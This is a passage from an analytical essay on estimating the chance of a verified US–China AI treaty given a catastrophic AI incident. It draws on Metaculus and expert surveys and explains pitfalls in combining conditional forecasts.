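Nobody has published a forecast of the chance of a verified US–China agreement given a catastrophic AI incident. The nearest figures come from a workshop that Metaculus held in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. About 20 experts and professional forecasters estimated a 30% chance that by 2025 the US would limit the computation used in training runs if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Several of them reasoned that such a catastrophe would make politicians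 consider ideas they had thought too extreme.

The threefold increase is useful evidence, but the workshop set a very low bar for a "moderate catastrophe". A disaster qualified if it led one senior official, such as a cabinet minister, from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Participants thought this 80% likely by 2030. A catastrophe with mass deaths should increase the chance of new American limits by more than threefold. On the other hand, an international agreement would also require politicians outside the United States to change their minds. Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency over large training runs, but the report doesn't give separate figures for that treaty with and without a catastrophe. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

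If the threefold increase applied to a verified agreement, a 30% chance of an incident and a 5.9% overall chance of an agreement would imply about an 11% chance of an agreement after an incident and 3.7% without one. An incident would come first in 56% of the cases with an agreement, which is less than three-quarters but well above the 30% expected if the two were independent.

A larger survey supports the direction of the effect but not its size. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, collected between April and June 2026. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make the governance of AI more coherent by 2035, and 9% thought it would have minimal effect. More than half thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment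 governance. An incident that each government blamed on the other could therefore push governance toward both coherence and fragmentation.

Brandt and Segal go further in the think tank's own summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, writing that respondents consider an accident the "most likely trigger for change". But the full results show only whether respondents thought each event would push toward or away from coherent governance, and a binding treaty also scored above 70%. Coherent governance could mean common technical standards without inspections. The survey also gives little idea of how Beijing would respond, because 84% of respondents were based in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific.

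Forecasters think even a much worse disaster, in which AI killed more than a million people, would probably not lead to an adequate policy response. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) put the chance of an insufficient response at 69% in February 2025, 75% a month later and 78% in October. The first figure came from only 22 people, so the rise may mean little.

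P(A|I) could fall outside the range of 22% to 31%, because governments might adopt an inspected treaty that was still insufficient, for example one that left out too many chips. They might also reduce the danger without a treaty, through strict domestic laws.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) considers the disaster and the response together. A conditional tree is a diagram of events in which each branch shows how the outcome of one event changes the chance of the next. The group, from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 24 people and turned their answers into 75 questions about early signs of danger from AI. They wanted to find the signs that would most change forecasts of human extinction by 2100, allowing for how likely each sign was.

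Superforecasters considered a future in which AI causes more than a million deaths that no human intended, and a panel of experts then finds that the global response has not noticeably reduced the risk of something similar. They gave this a 6% chance by 2050. On average, they thought it would make extinction 23 times as likely as they had previously estimated, though one person's strong opinion greatly influenced these results.

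The 6% and the Metaculus forecasts can be combined to estimate how likely the disaster itself is. If the chance of an inadequate response after a million deaths is 75%, the chance of those deaths by 2050 is about 8% (6% ÷ 0.75). This estimate is rough because it combines forecasts from two small groups that used slightly different definitions. But it implies that disasters on this scale add little to the overall chance of an agreement, because they are unlikely. Even if every adequate response included a verified agreement, they would add only about two percentage points by 2050. If most agreements are going to come from incidents, they will have to come mainly from smaller ones, after which governments would feel less pressure to act.

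### What goes wrong without the link

An estimate of the chance of an incident can be combined with an estimate of the response only if both define the incident the same way. Metaculus' 80% is for an incident that causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the 15% chance of an agreement in the example is for the response to a catastrophe. Combining them gives 12.4%, which is more than double the original total only because the definitions differ. A lower threshold for an incident should also lower the chance of an agreement after one, because the average incident is then less frightening.

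In the first example, an incident happens in 76% of the futures with an agreement and 27% of those without, because the incident comes first and makes an agreement more likely. The difference is therefore not evidence that agreements cause incidents. Testing whether agreements make incidents more or less likely would require comparing the risk after an agreement enters into force with the risk at the same time without one.

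Averaging forecasts can also hide the link. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an incident and a 25% chance of an agreement if it happens, while another gives 10% and 5%. The averages are 30% and 15%, which multiply to 4.5%. But multiplying each forecaster's own figures gives a 12.5% and a 0.5% chance of both, which average 6.5%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure whenever the forecasters who think an incident is more likely also think an agreement is more likely to follow one.

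Someone who treats the two events as independent will also fail to update their forecast when they should. If a catastrophic incident happened in 2027, the example's forecast for 2030 should rise from 5.9% to 15%. If 2028 ended without one, the forecast should fall to about 2%, even if relations between Washington and Beijing hadn't changed.

A higher chance of an agreement isn't always good news. If better safety work halved the chance of an incident in the example, the chance of an agreement by 2030 would fall from 5.9% to 4%, but the world would still be better off. Preparing a draft treaty and training inspectors can make an agreement more likely without making an incident more likely. If such work doubled the chance of an agreement after an incident, the total would rise from 5.9% to 10.4%.

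### Three guesses instead of one

The model replaces one guess with three, and Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of probabilities that nobody can justify applies to at least two of them. No past case closely resembles a catastrophic AI incident followed by talks on data centre inspections, so any estimate of the chance of an agreement after an incident rests mostly on judgment.

Splitting up a forecast can also change it without any new evidence. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters to work through 16 combinations of warning signs. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in an earlier survey. Five of the seven hadn't changed their minds, and most of the rise came from one person who went from 1% to 4.2%. That person may have been responding to events since the earlier survey, or just to imagining the scenarios.

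But some of the three guesses are better than others. Many people have forecast AI incidents, and some of those forecasts will be settled by 2032, years before anyone can score a forecast of an agreement by 2040. People who study arms control can also debate how governments respond to shocks without predicting how soon AI will cause one.

The guesses also have to be consistent with each other, which helps people catch their own mistakes. The chance of an agreement can't be lower than the chance of an incident followed by an agreement. Someone who sees a 50% chance of an incident by 2030, and a 30% chance of an agreement if one happens, can't put the total chance of an agreement at 6%, because it must be at least 15%. McCaslin and colleagues built a check of this kind into their survey and asked forecasters to revise any answers that failed it.

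The same check shows a problem with the illustrative figures for 2040. Their total of 31% is well above the 18% estimated from how long past weapons took to come under inspection. If the 18% is right, and there is a 60% chance of an incident and a 10% chance of an agreement without one, then the chance of an agreement after an incident is about 23%, roughly half the 45% in the example. Keeping the 45% would require a reason to think that governments would respond to an AI disaster much more readily than one would expect from the record of arms control.
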